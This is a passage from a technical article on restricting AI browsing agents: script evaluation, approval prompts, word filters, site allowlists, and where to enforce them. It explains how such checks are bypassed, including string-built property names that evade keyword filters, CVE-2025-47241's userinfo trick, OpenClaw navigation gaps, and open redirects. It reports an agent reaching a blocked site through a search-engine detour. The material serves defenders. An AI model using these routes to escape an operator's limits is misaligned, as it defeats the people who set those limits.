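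Setting browser.evaluateEnabled to false therefore disables both the evaluate command and the wait conditions that need code. Requests for either then fail with the error ACT_EVALUATE_DISABLED and HTTP status 403 ("forbidden"). Other forms of wait still work.

Other programs also have less obvious ways to run scripts. Claude's extension had a script tool in its standard mode, and sshh12 found that a faster mode had a separate one-letter command for JavaScript. Web addresses can also contain code, so Claudezilla, a tool for controlling Firefox, refuses addresses with the javascript and data schemes. To find such paths, a developer can check every input that accepts text from the model to see whether any software later runs that text as code.

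Turning off evaluation does not remove all access to session data. OpenClaw's control interface also has commands that read cookies, the site's stored data and the content of server replies, and the documentation mentions the switch only for evaluate and the wait function. An operator who wants to keep session data from the agent has to restrict those commands as well.

Without script evaluation, an agent needs more calls to handle long tables and cannot do tasks like Willison's chart labels. This affects developers most, because they use script evaluation to inspect and repair their own pages. Someone who wants an agent to book a restaurant or summarise an article will seldom notice its absence.

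### Approval for each script

An agent that asks the user before running each script can still use scripts, but this protects the user only if they can judge the code. Most people can't read JavaScript, and a programmer who has approved twenty harmless scripts may not read the next one carefully. Zenity Labs expects this approval fatigue to push users towards the mode that doesn't require approval.

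Approving a general plan requires less attention from the user but gives them less control. In Zenity's test, the user approved a plan to summarise the open page, and Claude then opened Wikipedia, which the plan did not mention. For scripts, approval should cover the exact code and the page in which it will run. Even then, a short script may load more code that the user has not seen from another server. The software should block this or treat the additional code as a new request.

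The approval mechanism can fail too. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled commands that contain code. A strict setting required explicit approval for these commands, but if the request timed out, the fallback could let them run anyway. The commands ran on the host computer, but the same mistake would be just as serious with scripts in a web page. In either case, an unanswered request should count as a refusal.

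A classifier can approve scripts without interrupting the user, as Anthropic's automatic mode does for actions in general. It will sometimes block legitimate work, and an attacker can look for harmful code that it wrongly approves. It is still better at reading code than most users, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

### Filtering forbidden words

A filter searches the script's text for dangerous names and rejects the script if it finds one. Claudezilla's *Security* describes a filter that blocks patterns including fetch (a function that sends requests), eval and access to cookies. The documentation presents it as preventing exfiltration through evaluated JavaScript, but a word filter cannot guarantee that.

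A filter that checks a script for forbidden names can be bypassed because JavaScript lets a program refer to a property by a piece of text, which the program can put together while it runs. As a harmless example, document.title and document["ti" + "tle"] both return the title of a page, but the word "title" appears nowhere in the second expression. The filter checks the code before it runs, so it can't match a name that hasn't been put together yet. A script can also take the pieces of a name from the page, and on a hostile page the attacker controls those pieces.

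A longer list of words doesn't solve the problem, because browsers offer many ways to do the same thing. For example, a page can contact a server without calling fetch, by loading an image or submitting a form. Rice's theorem (1953) also implies that no procedure can determine from the text of every program whether it will ever perform a certain action, so a filter must reject some harmless scripts or accept some harmful ones.

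Simple filters can block harmless scripts. A filter that searches for "eval" would reject a script that looks for the word "medieval" in a museum's catalogue, and a filter on "cookie" would hinder an agent trying to close a cookie notice. The agent may then rewrite its code until it passes, which is behaviour the filter should not encourage.

A filter can still stop crude attacks and accidents. Rules that the browser enforces while the script runs are stronger because they apply to the request itself, whatever name the script used. For example, a content security policy can permit connections only to certain servers. It doesn't cover every route by which data can leave a page, so it works best with limits outside the browser.

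### Scripts only on listed sites

An operator can also let an agent run scripts on some sites and limit it to clicking on all others. This suits a developer testing an unfinished website, particularly in a separate browser profile without personal logins. The agent can then inspect and change the test site freely, and a hijacked script can't read the developer's email because the profile isn't logged in to it.

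An allowlist works less well for the sites where scripts would save an ordinary user the most time. These are often mail services, shared documents and project trackers, which hold private data next to text written by strangers. Once such a site is on the list, instructions injected into that text can lead the agent to run scripts with the page's full authority.

The University of Washington result means that the software must check the allowlist against the origin of the frame where the script will run, not only the address at the top of the tab, because a permitted page can contain frames from other origins. This check must happen immediately before the script runs, since the page may have changed since the agent last looked. The allowlist also relies on the navigation limits around it. Corgea's *Browser interaction routes could pivot into local CDP and regain file reads* describes how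 those limits failed in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.9, when page interactions, including scripts, could lead the browser to forbidden addresses.

Products don't always offer this separation. Anthropic lets administrators set allowlists and blocklists for its extension, but these control access to whole sites. Anthropic's article for administrators lists no setting for allowing clicks on a site while forbidding scripts there. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the extension in auto mode, the classifier's approval of a browser call can also replace the extension's own check of the site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*. The extension's check still applies if the user's rules deny it access to at least one site.

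### Narrow tools in place of free code

Most page scripts do a few common jobs, such as reading text or filling in a form. Developers can write the code for these jobs in advance and let the model choose only the inputs. The page still runs JavaScript, but neither the model nor an attacker who controls it can write the code. sshh12 describes in detail several such tools that Claude's extension had in March 2026.

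| Job | Fixed tool | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Read an article | get_page_text returns the main text, up to 50,000 characters by default | Data outside the main text |
| Describe the page | read_page returns the accessibility tree, with a reference for each element | The site's variables and data it has not displayed |
| Find a control | find returns up to 20 matches for a description | Searches with many results; each search also needs a second call to a model |
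| Fill in a field | form_input sets the value and notifies the page of the change | Custom controls that are not ordinary form fields |
| Add labels to a chart | None | Willison's task, which needed code for one particular charting library |

These calls are much easier to check than arbitrary code. A call to form_input specifies the field and the value, and the tool confirms that the page still belongs to the same site before it acts. But a narrow tool can still reveal too much. The extension also had a tool that listed a page's network requests, without their headers or contents. Zenity Labs points out that the addresses alone can contain login tokens and session identifiers.

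The typed actions that Jiang and colleagues propose cover larger units of work. For example, get_direction takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. Prewritten Playwright code fills in the fields on Google Maps and reads the result. The agent can still write a program with loops and conditions, but the program gets its web data through these functions. Each function can have conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and the software can log its inputs and outputs.

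Covering many websites with typed actions is difficult because somebody has to write each action and repair it when the website changes. Jiang and colleagues accept that typed actions won't cover the whole web at first, and suggest that outside developers could supply them before websites do. That would speed up adoption, but it would also mean running a stranger's code with the user's logins, so the user would need a reason to trust each author. Smaller actions also allow more precise rules. If a shop offers search, basket and checkout as separate actions, a rule can permit the first two and require confirmation for the third, which wouldn't be possible if a single action covered the whole purchase.

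WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets websites write their own tools for agents. Each page describes its functions to the agent, including their names, purposes and inputs. A site could already run the code behind these tools in its own page, so WebMCP gives a hostile site no additional script access. The danger is in the text that the agent reads. According to Search Engine Journal's account of the Chrome guidance, attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description or in the data it returns. For example, an honest shop's tool can return a customer review that contains hidden instructions.

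Chrome's developers recommend limiting the length of replies, restricting interactions between origins, and asking the user to confirm actions. Websites can also mark a tool as read-only or its output as untrusted, and name the origins that may use it. These marks help with honest sites, but a hostile site can mislabel its tools. Even a read-only tool can disclose private information, so the read-only mark alone doesn't justify skipping every check. On websites without such tools, the agent still has to read and click.

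## What an entry on a site allowlist permits

An operator who adds example.com to a navigation allowlist probably means one company's website, but the software only compares text, so the entry may permit more or less than the operator intended. Tools differ on whether the entry covers www.example.com, an unencrypted connection or a second server on port 8080.

### From a single page to a whole domain

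These are the usual units of permission, roughly from narrow to wide, for an imaginary shop:

| Unit | Example | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | `https://shop.example.com/orders/17?view=print` | One page in one form |
| Path | `shop.example.com/orders` | Addresses on this host whose path begins with /orders |
| Origin | `https://shop.example.com:443` | Everything on this host under one scheme and port |
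| Host | `shop.example.com` | Everything on this host, often under any scheme and port |
| Host with subdomains | `*.shop.example.com` | Also eu.shop.example.com and any other name that ends this way |
| Registrable domain | example.com with everything below it | Also blog.example.com, mail.example.com and the company's other hosts |

A registrable domain is the part of a domain name that a person or company can register, such as example.com or example.co.uk. Browsers identify it using the Public Suffix List, which lists the endings under which people can register names. Software cannot find it by counting dots, because the ending co.uk has two parts and com has one.

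Allowlisting full addresses suits pages that rarely change. Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format* describes an administrator who blocks YouTube but permits two videos, identified by the query in their addresses. An address can contain the same query field twice, with a permitted video in one and a different video in the other. Chrome therefore requires every occurrence to match the allowlist entry, although one match is enough for a blocklist entry. But an agent that searches, sorts and fills a basket constantly opens new addresses, and nobody can list them all in advance.

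Paths are more practical, although tools match them differently. Chrome matches any path that starts with the one in the entry, so an entry for /stuff also covers /stuffing. Under the rules in Coder's *Rules Engine Documentation*, `/api/*` covers addresses below /api but not /api itself. Paths are also a weak boundary inside the browser. The same-origin policy ignores them, so a script on a permitted page can fetch a page under a forbidden path on the same origin and display its text. Some Chrome policies accept only origins without paths, according to Google's *Enterprise policy URL pattern format*.

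The scheme matters because an entry that covers http can let in text from people with no connection to the site. Whoever runs a café's wireless network, for example, can replace an unencrypted http page with their own text. The port matters on machines that run several servers, such as a public website on port 443 and an administration page on 8080. In the address filter of the automation platform ByteChef, an entry without a port permits every port.

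An allowlist entry that covers subdomains saves work when a company spreads its service over many hosts, but it is only as safe as the worst-maintained host, as the ShadowPrompt flaw in Anthropic's extension showed.

### The same entry in different tools

Allowlist formats differ most in how they treat subdomains. In Chrome's format, a bare host includes all its subdomains, and a dot in front limits the entry to the exact host. A bare host also includes its subdomains in GitHub's agent workflows (GitHub's *Network Permissions*), in the network filter that Cisco's *Wildcards and Destination Lists* describes, and at Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents. Cisco's filter doesn't accept asterisks.

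In Browser Use, an entry for a bare host permits only that host, and putting an asterisk in front also permits its subdomains. The same is true of agent-browser, a command-line program through which AI models control a browser (agent-browser's *Security*). In OpenClaw's blocklist, by contrast, `*.example.com` does not block example.com itself, and OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* advises operators to add both. The example in Cloudflare's *Changelog* for its hosted browsers also lists both forms, which gives the same result under either rule.

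If someone mistakenly leaves the bare domain out of an allowlist, the agent cannot open a page it needs, and somebody soon notices. The same mistake in a blocklist leaves the forbidden site open, and nothing draws attention to the error.

The next table shows how three allowlist entries apply to eight addresses. The results are based on a repaired version of Browser Use's checker, from a fork (a modified copy of the project) that Glama hosts. The last column shows where other tools or Browser Use's own documentation differ.

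| Address | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | `https://example.com:8080` | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/orders/17` | Yes | Yes | No | OpenClaw's wildcard does not match |
| `http://example.com/` | Yes | Yes | No | Browser Use's documentation limits the first two entries to https |
| `https://www.example.com/` | No | Yes | No | The bare host matches in Chromium's format and at Browserbase |
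| `https://example.com:8080/` | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenClaw's wildcard does not match |
| `http://example.com:8080/` | Yes | Yes | No | As for the other http address |
| `https://www.example.com:8080/` | No | Yes | No | The first and third entries match in Chromium's format |
| `https://notexample.com/` | No | No | No | None |
| `https://example.com.test/` | No | No | No | None |

The last two addresses look similar but belong to other owners. Because notexample.com ends in the same letters as the permitted name, a checker has to look for a dot before that name to refuse it. The host in the last row begins with the permitted name, so a checker that compares only the start of an address can wrongly accept it. The copy on Glama compares entries that include a scheme in this way. An operator can make such an entry safer by ending it with a slash, which marks the end of the host and port.

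The third entry is the only one that distinguishes between the two servers on example.com. Playwright MCP uses origins of this kind, and according to a copy of its documentation at Mintlify, such an entry matches only that exact origin. The documentation also shows a wildcard for the port, which is useful to developers whose test server changes ports.

The length of a list can also change what its entries permit. According to its documentation from October 2026, Browser Use converts lists of 100 or more domains into a faster form that no longer supports patterns. It then checks each name only with and without www. Adding a hundredth entry could therefore stop `*.example.com` from permitting mail.example.com.

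Browser Use does not allow a wildcard for the top-level domain, as in `example.*`, because someone else may own the same name under another one. Cisco allows entries that cover a whole top-level domain, such as `com`, but warns against adding them to an allowlist.

### When an allowlist and a blocklist conflict

Many tools accept both kinds of list, and an address can match both. Suppose an operator permits all of example.com except payroll.example.com. A second operator blocks all of example.com except help.example.com. The result depends on which entry takes precedence:

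| Rule | payroll.example.com, blocked within a permitted domain | help.example.com, permitted within a blocked domain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist first | Refused | Refused |
| Most specific entry first | Refused | Opened |
| Allowlist first | Opened | Opened |

OpenClaw and Playwright MCP check the blocklist first, and Anthropic says the blocklist for its Chrome extension applies regardless of other settings. Chrome itself uses the most specific entry, looking first for the longest matching host, then for the longest path and the most query fields. If entries tie, the allowlist takes precedence. In Browser Use the allowlist always takes precedence, so the first operator's exception for the payroll site has no effect.

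Checking the blocklist first is the easiest rule to use safely, because a new allowlist entry can never override a blocklist entry. Chrome's rule is more flexible, but an administrator has to compare entries to predict the result.

An allowlist's effect also depends on the default. Chrome opens any address that matches no entry, so an allowlist restricts nothing there unless the administrator also blocks everything with `*`. The checker on Glama treats an empty allowlist as no restriction, so if a program fails to fill in the list, the agent can go anywhere. In the same case, agent-browser stops with an error.

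A blocklist cannot keep up with attackers who register new hosts. There are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter names under .com alone, and an attacker needs only one that is available and not yet reported. Commercial filters reduce the work by sorting sites into categories. AWS updates its categories as new domains appear, so customers can block gambling sites without naming each one. But a filter may classify an attacker's new site as an ordinary blog.

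Blocklists work better for sites that need protection from the agent. A company can name its payroll system, bank and administration pages, and the list stays short and changes slowly.

### CVE-2025-47241: two readings of one address

Even a well-chosen entry fails if the checker and the browser treat different parts of an address as the host. This happened in Browser Use's open-source library, where the flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-47241. The security firm ARIMLABS.AI found it while manually reviewing the code, according to the advisory in CIRCL's *ghsa-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025).

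A web address can contain a username and password in front of the host, a holdover from an old way of logging in. An @ sign separates them from the host. A colon separates the username from the password, and another colon can separate the host from the port. The faulty checker worked as follows:

1. It took everything between the scheme and the path.
2. To remove the port, it cut this text at the first colon and kept the part before it.
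3. It compared the remaining text with the permitted domains.

This gave the right result for ordinary addresses. But if an address contained a username and password, the first colon came after the username, so the checker compared the username with the list. An attacker could use a permitted domain as the username and put any other host after the @ sign. The checker would approve the address, and the browser would connect to that host.

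The flaw let an attacker bypass the allowlist to reach any host. The advisory's demonstration opened an internal address on the machine running the browser. All versions up to 0.1.44 had the flaw, and version 0.1.45 fixed it. The public description appeared on 3 May 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), and the detailed advisory followed two days later. The Python community's vulnerability database did not add an entry until June 2026 (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*).

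Assessments of its severity differ widely. Both scores below use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| | GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) | OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.0, medium | 9.3, critical |
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | High |
| Unauthorised changes | Minor | None |
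| Loss of availability | None | Minor |

Both scorers assume that the attacker works over the network, needs no account or help from the user, and can cause damage beyond the faulty program. Their scores differ mainly on confidentiality. The lower scorer counts only the filter's failure to refuse an address, while the higher scorer also counts what the agent might then read. The higher score is more realistic for an agent on a company network, where internal services may hold private data, and the lower score for a browser without logins or access to a private network. In either case, the attacker must first get the agent to open the prepared address, which is an argument for rating the difficulty as high.

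The repaired checker on Glama gets the host from Python's address parser instead of cutting up the text itself. The parser returns the host without the login data or the port. If it finds no host, the checker refuses the address. The tests on Glama include eight addresses with a permitted name in the username, all of which the checker must refuse. A ninth has ordinary login data in front of example.com, and the checker must accept it.

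A checker must parse an address exactly as the browser does. A general-purpose parser is much safer than cutting text by hand, but it may still read an address differently from the browser. Browsers follow a standard for repairing many irregular addresses, for example by treating a backslash as a slash, and general-purpose parsers often don't make the same repairs. The safest method is to parse the address once by the browser's rules, check the resulting host, and give the browser the cleaned-up address. An operator can also refuse every address that contains login data, which ByteChef offers as a setting. This disrupts little browsing, because few websites still use such addresses. Refusing them does not stop redirects from taking the browser to another host after the check.

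### Hosts where many strangers write

An allowlist entry identifies whoever runs the server, but on many popular hosts other people write the content. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from the security firm PromptArmor, discusses several such hosts that developers often permit for coding agents. Browsing agents have the same problem with these hosts, and the best available unit to allow depends on how each host arranges its addresses.

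- On GitHub, the path names the owner and the project, so an entry can be limited to one project. But strangers can write issues and comments there, so even an entry for a single issue would have let in the text that hijacked Operator.
- On docs.google.com, the path contains a long identifier for the document and does not name its author. An entry for the host permits everyone's documents and forms. An entry for one document is much narrower, but anyone with editing rights can change the text after the operator has approved it.
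- Cloud storage often gives each customer a separate host. The wildcard `*.amazonaws.com` permits a company's own storage bucket (a named container for files) along with the bucket an attacker opened yesterday. The exact host of the company's bucket excludes the attacker's.
- Services such as GitHub Pages give each user a subdomain of github.io. Here too an exact host identifies the account, and a wildcard lets in every user of the service.

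PromptArmor recommends approving a cloud customer's exact host instead of a wildcard. Software could enforce part of this advice with the Public Suffix List, which includes github.io and many similar endings. A tool that refuses `*.co.uk` as too broad could refuse `*.github.io` for the same reason. But the list has gaps because companies have to request their own entries.

A page's address does not show who wrote a comment, a product review or a shared paragraph on it. An allowlist can therefore reduce the number of possible authors but cannot exclude hostile ones. Many of the sites that host such content also accept uploads, so an attacker may be able to use them to receive stolen data.

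### What narrow entries cost

Narrow entries give more protection, but ordinary tasks then fail in ways that are hard to predict. Logging in is a common example because many websites send the user to another company's login page and back. Browser Use tells developers to list every domain along the way. An example in an older version of its documentation, also on Glama, permits both docs.google.com and accounts.google.com, which the agent needs in order to log in and open a document.

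Payment pages cause similar trouble, because the frame with the card fields often comes from a payment company's host. Browser Use has a separate setting for the hosts where an agent may enter a stored password or card number, and it checks the frame's host. Permission for the shop therefore doesn't cover the payment fields, and the developer has to add the payment company's host separately. In this setting a bare host includes its subdomains, unlike in Browser Use's navigation list. Some banks also ask the customer to confirm a purchase on the bank's own page. That page's host depends on the customer's card, so the developer can't list it in advance for every customer.

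Most websites also load scripts, images and fonts from content delivery networks, servers that distribute files for many sites. If the allowlist applies to these background requests but omits the networks, the page may open without its layout or working buttons. Of the five entries in the example list in agent-browser's documentation, two are for the application itself and three are for delivery hosts. One of them, cdn.jsdelivr.net, serves files from any public package on npm, a library of JavaScript code to which anyone can contribute. To make the page work, the operator has to permit another host where strangers publish. Browserbase avoids broken pages by checking only the main page's address, but then the list does not restrict anything the page loads.

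A site that uses different domains for different countries needs an entry for each one. The tests on Glama list google.com and google.co.uk separately because neither is a subdomain of the other. An agent working for a traveller may fail when a shop redirects it to a local version whose domain isn't on the allowlist.

Allowlists also become outdated. When a website changes its login provider or moves its images to another host, a task can stop working until somebody finds the missing host and adds it. Outdated permissions are harder to notice because nothing breaks. If a company gives up its domain, a stranger can register it, and the old entry then permits the stranger's site.

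Anthropic advises administrators to start with a restrictive allowlist and widen it as they gain experience. This keeps early mistakes small, but each failed task creates pressure to add a broader entry. An administrator who has added a fifth storage host by hand may well replace all five with `*.amazonaws.com`, which ends complaints about blocked tasks but also lets the agent reach content hosted there by any other customer of the service. Recording a review date for each entry and the task that required it would make such broad entries easier to remove later.

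## Where the limit is enforced, from the tool call to the network

An allowlist works only if every request the browser sends is checked against it. Developers can place this check at six points: in the agent's tool for opening addresses, in software that intercepts the browser's requests, in an extension, in an administrator-set browser policy, in a modified browser, or in a proxy or firewall outside the browser. A check in the tool takes a few lines of code but misses most requests. A firewall catches nearly all of them but usually can't distinguish between pages on the same site.

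### One purchase, eight requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp, and the allowlist contains only the shop's main host. The purchase can still produce requests to eight other hosts:

- **Typed address:** the agent opens a price comparison site.
- **Clicked link:** the agent follows a link from the shop to the lamp's manufacturer.
- **Redirect:** the shop's server sends the browser on to its branch in another country.
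- **Embedded frame:** the checkout page loads a payment company's card form.
- **Image:** the product photos come from a content delivery network.
- **Pop-up login:** the shop opens a new window at an identity provider, a company that handles logins for other sites.
- **Service worker request:** a service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle requests in the background. The shop's service worker sends usage data to an analytics company.
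- **WebSocket:** this is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The shop's help chat uses one.

The table shows where a well-built check could refuse each request before it leaves.

| Request | Open-address tool | Request interception | Extension | Administrator policy | Modified browser | Firewall that filters by host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
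| Clicked link | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redirect | No | Depends on the library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded frame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pop-up login | No | Sometimes misses the first request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service worker request | No | Often not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| WebSocket | No | Only with extra code in the page | Opening only | No | Yes | Opening only |

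The column for the modified browser describes what a developer could build, and existing products often check less than they could. Images matter because an image's address can carry stolen data, as a page's address can. But a check that blocks all eight requests also blocks the purchase until the operator adds at least the payment company and the identity provider to the allowlist.

### The open-address tool

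The easiest place to check an address is the tool the agent uses to open it. The software compares the address with the list before the browser does anything, and if it refuses the address, the model gets an error message explaining why. However, this check only covers addresses that the model writes out itself.

Meng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that an agent can get around a block on direct navigation without any help from an attacker. Using the Operator attack as their example, they blocked a Browser Use agent from navigating directly to Hacker News. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. They do not report how often this happened, but the design allows it because the block doesn't cover clicks on links. Blocking DuckDuckGo as well would not solve the problem, because the agent could still reach Hacker News from any other page that links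 to it.

The software can also look at the tab's address after each action and close the page if the list forbids it. This catches the search-engine detour, but only if the developer remembers to include the check after every action that can change the page.

### The navigation flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw had several gaps of this kind in 2026. Before version 2026.4.9, it checked the addresses the agent asked to open, but a click or a script could still take the browser to an address that this check would have refused. In the worst case, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35631* (2026), the browser could reach its own debugging interface on the same machine, which accepts CDP commands, and from there create or read pages that display local files. The fix checks the address again after such navigations and blocks forbidden targets.

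Several related flaws needed separate fixes:

- Version 2026.4.8 fixed an earlier case in which interactions triggered navigations that skipped the normal checks, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41912* (2026).
- Version 2026.4.10 fixed two more. Key presses and typed text that submitted a form could avoid the check after the action (OSV's *CVE-2026-43580* (2026)), and the commands for a browser session that was already open could bypass the guard (OSV's *CVE-2026-43573* (2026)).
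- Version 2026.5.18 fixed a case in which an action caused a navigation after the initial check, and a later script could read the page it reached. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) rates this one as high severity, 7.7 out of 10.

The check seems to have been in the wrong place, because clicks, key presses and scripts each needed their own guard, and every missing guard left a way around the limit. Each of these actions has to send a request to open a page from a server, so one check on the request can cover them all.

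A check after the action also comes too late to prevent exfiltration, because the browser has already sent the request, along with any private data in it, when the software reads the new address. The check can still keep the agent from reading a forbidden page. OpenClaw now describes this final check as detection and quarantine. Its current guard also intercepts forbidden page and frame loads before the browser sends the HTTP request, during an action and for a short time afterwards.

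### Request interception in the browser

An automation library can use CDP to pause a request, inspect its address, method and content, and refuse it. The library reads the request inside the browser, so encryption doesn't prevent this inspection. The agent's software already has this connection to the browser, so the operator doesn't need to install anything else.

OpenClaw lists several gaps in interception: redirects, the first request of a pop-up window, service worker traffic, page code that runs after the guard's time window, and some background requests. A hostile page could use a simple timer to delay its code until that window ends. Chrome may also connect to a server in advance when it predicts that the user will go there. OpenClaw tries to switch this prediction off when it starts a new browser, but says that other browsers, and those that stay open when its control service restarts,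 may lack this protection.

Whether a rule covers redirects depends on the library. CDP can pause a request again after each redirect, but Playwright's ordinary routing applies a rule only to the first address. The origin lists in Playwright MCP accordingly come with a warning that they are "not a security boundary", do not affect redirects, and can be deliberately bypassed. To get past such a list, an attacker therefore only needs a page on a permitted site that forwards visitors to any address it is given, and many sites have had such pages.

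Playwright advises operators to rely on the permissions of the client, the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. These permissions can forbid a tool, but they can't determine where a permitted click will lead, so they don't replace a check on the request. Playwright MCP also has a switch that blocks service workers. This closes one gap, but the main drawback is that some sites lose offline functions.

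The interception in agent-browser covers more, applying the allowlist to pages and to the images, scripts and other files they load. WebSockets need a different method, so agent-browser replaces the JavaScript function that opens them with one that checks the list. A script could restore the original function, so agent-browser recommends turning off script evaluation when the allowlist is in use. It also disables WebRTC, the browser technology for direct audio, video and data connections, because its traffic bypasses the interception. Video calls therefore do not work in these sessions.

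Agent-browser won't start with an allowlist it cannot enforce. This rules out allowlists for Safari, iOS and the Ladybird browser. It also rules them out for browsers that are already running, saved profiles and restored sessions, where a page might run before the controls are in place. This is much safer than accepting the list and enforcing only part of it, but it means the agent can't use a profile that is already logged in and has to log in again in a fresh session. There is a smaller gap with cloud browsers, where agent-browser can't block anything loaded before it connects.

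Chrome DevTools MCP, which gives AI models access to Chrome's debugging tools, has both a blocklist and an allowlist. According to Chrome for Developers, the blocklist covers pages and the files they load, and the allowlist needs Chrome 149 or later. Any regularly updated copy of Chrome now meets this requirement, since Google was already announcing features of Chrome 152 in August 2026. Hosted browsers can lag behind. Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist* (2026) reports a test that month with Kitesurf, a Cloudflare browser for AI agents that identified itself as Chrome 145. The connection succeeded, but the first operation failed with a version error.

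Kitesurf worked once the allowlist was removed. The tester then limited the agent to a few operations and found no visits to forbidden addresses in the log afterwards. That may be acceptable for a test site without private data, but a log can only show a leak after it has happened. The error was the right behaviour for the tool, even though it pushes users towards removing the allowlist.

### A browser extension

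A browser extension can check requests from every tab, whichever agent is using the browser. It can also read the page, which lets CELLMATE check a basket's total before permitting the order. Meng and colleagues built their prototype as a Chrome extension because users can install one easily. In their tests, it increased the load time for a series of pages by 7.25% to 15%.

The extension can refuse to open a WebSocket, but judging the messages on an open one is much harder because many sites encode them in their own formats. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to future work. In the lamp example, the extension could only allow or block the whole help chat.

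An extension's security depends on the browser it runs in. CELLMATE assumes that no other extension interferes with requests and that the agent can't change the browser's settings, open local files or use the developer tools. These assumptions are reasonable on a company computer where an administrator controls the browser. They are less safe on a personal computer, where the user may have a dozen extensions and an agent that can open the settings page might switch off the protection.

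The agent may also have tools outside the browser, such as a separate program for downloading pages, and a browser extension does not receive their requests. *IPI-proxy* (2026), a tool for testing agents against prompt injection, uses a network proxy for this reason. The same proxy can test an agent that switches between Playwright, a plain HTTP program and a retrieval tool.

### Browser policy set by an administrator

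Chrome, Edge and Firefox accept lists of permitted and forbidden sites from an administrator. Neither web pages nor injected instructions can change these lists. AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) demonstrates such a list on a hosted browser for agents. The policy blocked everything except AWS sites, so Chrome displayed an error page when Playwright tried to open Wikipedia. The settings of a single session can't override such a policy, so a security team can maintain the list without changing the agent's code.

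In Chromium's source code, the policy check runs when a navigation starts and again at every redirect. It also covers embedded frames, but not images, scripts or background requests. Firefox covers and excludes the same kinds of requests. A comment in Mozilla's code explains that blocking the excluded ones could break pages unexpectedly, and recommends extensions or a company firewall for administrators who want to block every connection to a site. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* likewise recommends the lists for basic management and a filtering proxy or extension for anything stronger.

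Rules about paths are even less reliable than rules about hosts. Microsoft's *Block access to a list of URLs* gives an example for Edge. If an administrator blocks contoso.com/abc, a user can still open contoso.com and click a link to the blocked page when the site uses JavaScript to change the content without reloading, as many modern sites do. Edge also ignores every entry after the thousandth, so sites near the end of a long blocklist may be left unblocked without warning.

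A leading dot also causes mistakes. In Chrome's list, it limits an entry to the exact host, as in the example `.exact.hostname.com` in Microsoft's documentation, but AWS's post says it adds subdomains. AWS may have confused Chrome's format with that of its own firewall, where a leading dot includes subdomains. An administrator who uses both has to write the same permission differently in each.

Setting a policy takes little work if a company already manages its browsers, but the policy usually applies to the whole browser or profile, so it also restricts any person who shares it with the agent. Nor can a policy remove the developer tools from the agent's browser without breaking the agent. AWS warns that removing them disables CDP, so the connection appears to work, but Chrome rejects the commands and the agent's actions time out.

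### A modified browser

Developers who change the browser itself can check every connection where it starts and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Meng and colleagues consider this the strongest form of control, but it requires either the browser maker's support or a team that maintains its own version of the browser.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) suggests that enforcing limits inside the browser slows an agent only slightly. The researchers built SOPGuard, a mechanism that keeps data from different origins apart when an agent works with them, into the open-source browser BrowserOS. On their own benchmark, violations fell to zero, task performance remained comparable, and running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%. SOPGuard does not enforce a site list, but comparing a host with a list is unlikely to take longer. Maintenance is probably a much larger burden than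 the slowdown, because Chromium receives frequent security fixes and a modified browser that adopts them late exposes its users to known attacks.

Chrome has a built-in network allowlist called Connection Allowlists, which lets a website send the browser a list of permitted destinations along with its page. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* says the feature covers traffic including navigations, redirects, script requests and WebRTC. Helme, in *connection allowlist a network firewall built into the browser*, adds WebSockets and says the browser blocks a forbidden connection before it leaves the machine, whatever code started it. Google introduced the feature in Chrome 152 after a trial that began with Chrome 148.

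This would close many of the gaps in request interception, but the website writes the list, and a hostile website has no reason to write a strict one. The list also applies to a particular page, so it probably wouldn't stop the agent from typing a new address. An honest shop could still use it to keep a hijacked script from sending a customer's data elsewhere. The shop would have to put its login provider on the list, since Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that a strict list can prevent users from signing in.

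### A proxy or firewall outside the browser

Egress control works on the traffic that leaves the browser, so it does not matter whether a click, a redirect or a service worker caused a request. How much the filter can read depends on its type. When the agent orders the lamp, the three common types have access to the following information:

| Type of filter | What it can read | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
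| Simple firewall | A numerical IP address and port 443 | A list of IP addresses |
| Firewall that reads host names | shop.example.com | Inspection of the start of each encrypted connection |
| Decrypting proxy | The full address, the method and the contents of the order form | A certificate that the browser trusts |

IP addresses alone are a poor basis for a site list, because downloading a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both look like a connection to some address on port 443 (*AgentBouncer*, 2026). AgentBouncer, a system for controlling coding agents, therefore permits connections only to the agent's own machine and to a proxy that checks each request in full. A browsing agent needs a stricter rule, because its own machine may run services that the agent should not open.

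Most encrypted connections begin with a message that contains the host's name in readable form. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) shows how a firewall can compare this name with an allowlist without decrypting the traffic. AWS also notes that software can get past the filter by falsifying the name, and that Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension of the encryption protocol, can hide the real name from the firewall. A script in a web page can't normally falsify the name, so that risk is greater for agents that can also run programs outside the browser.

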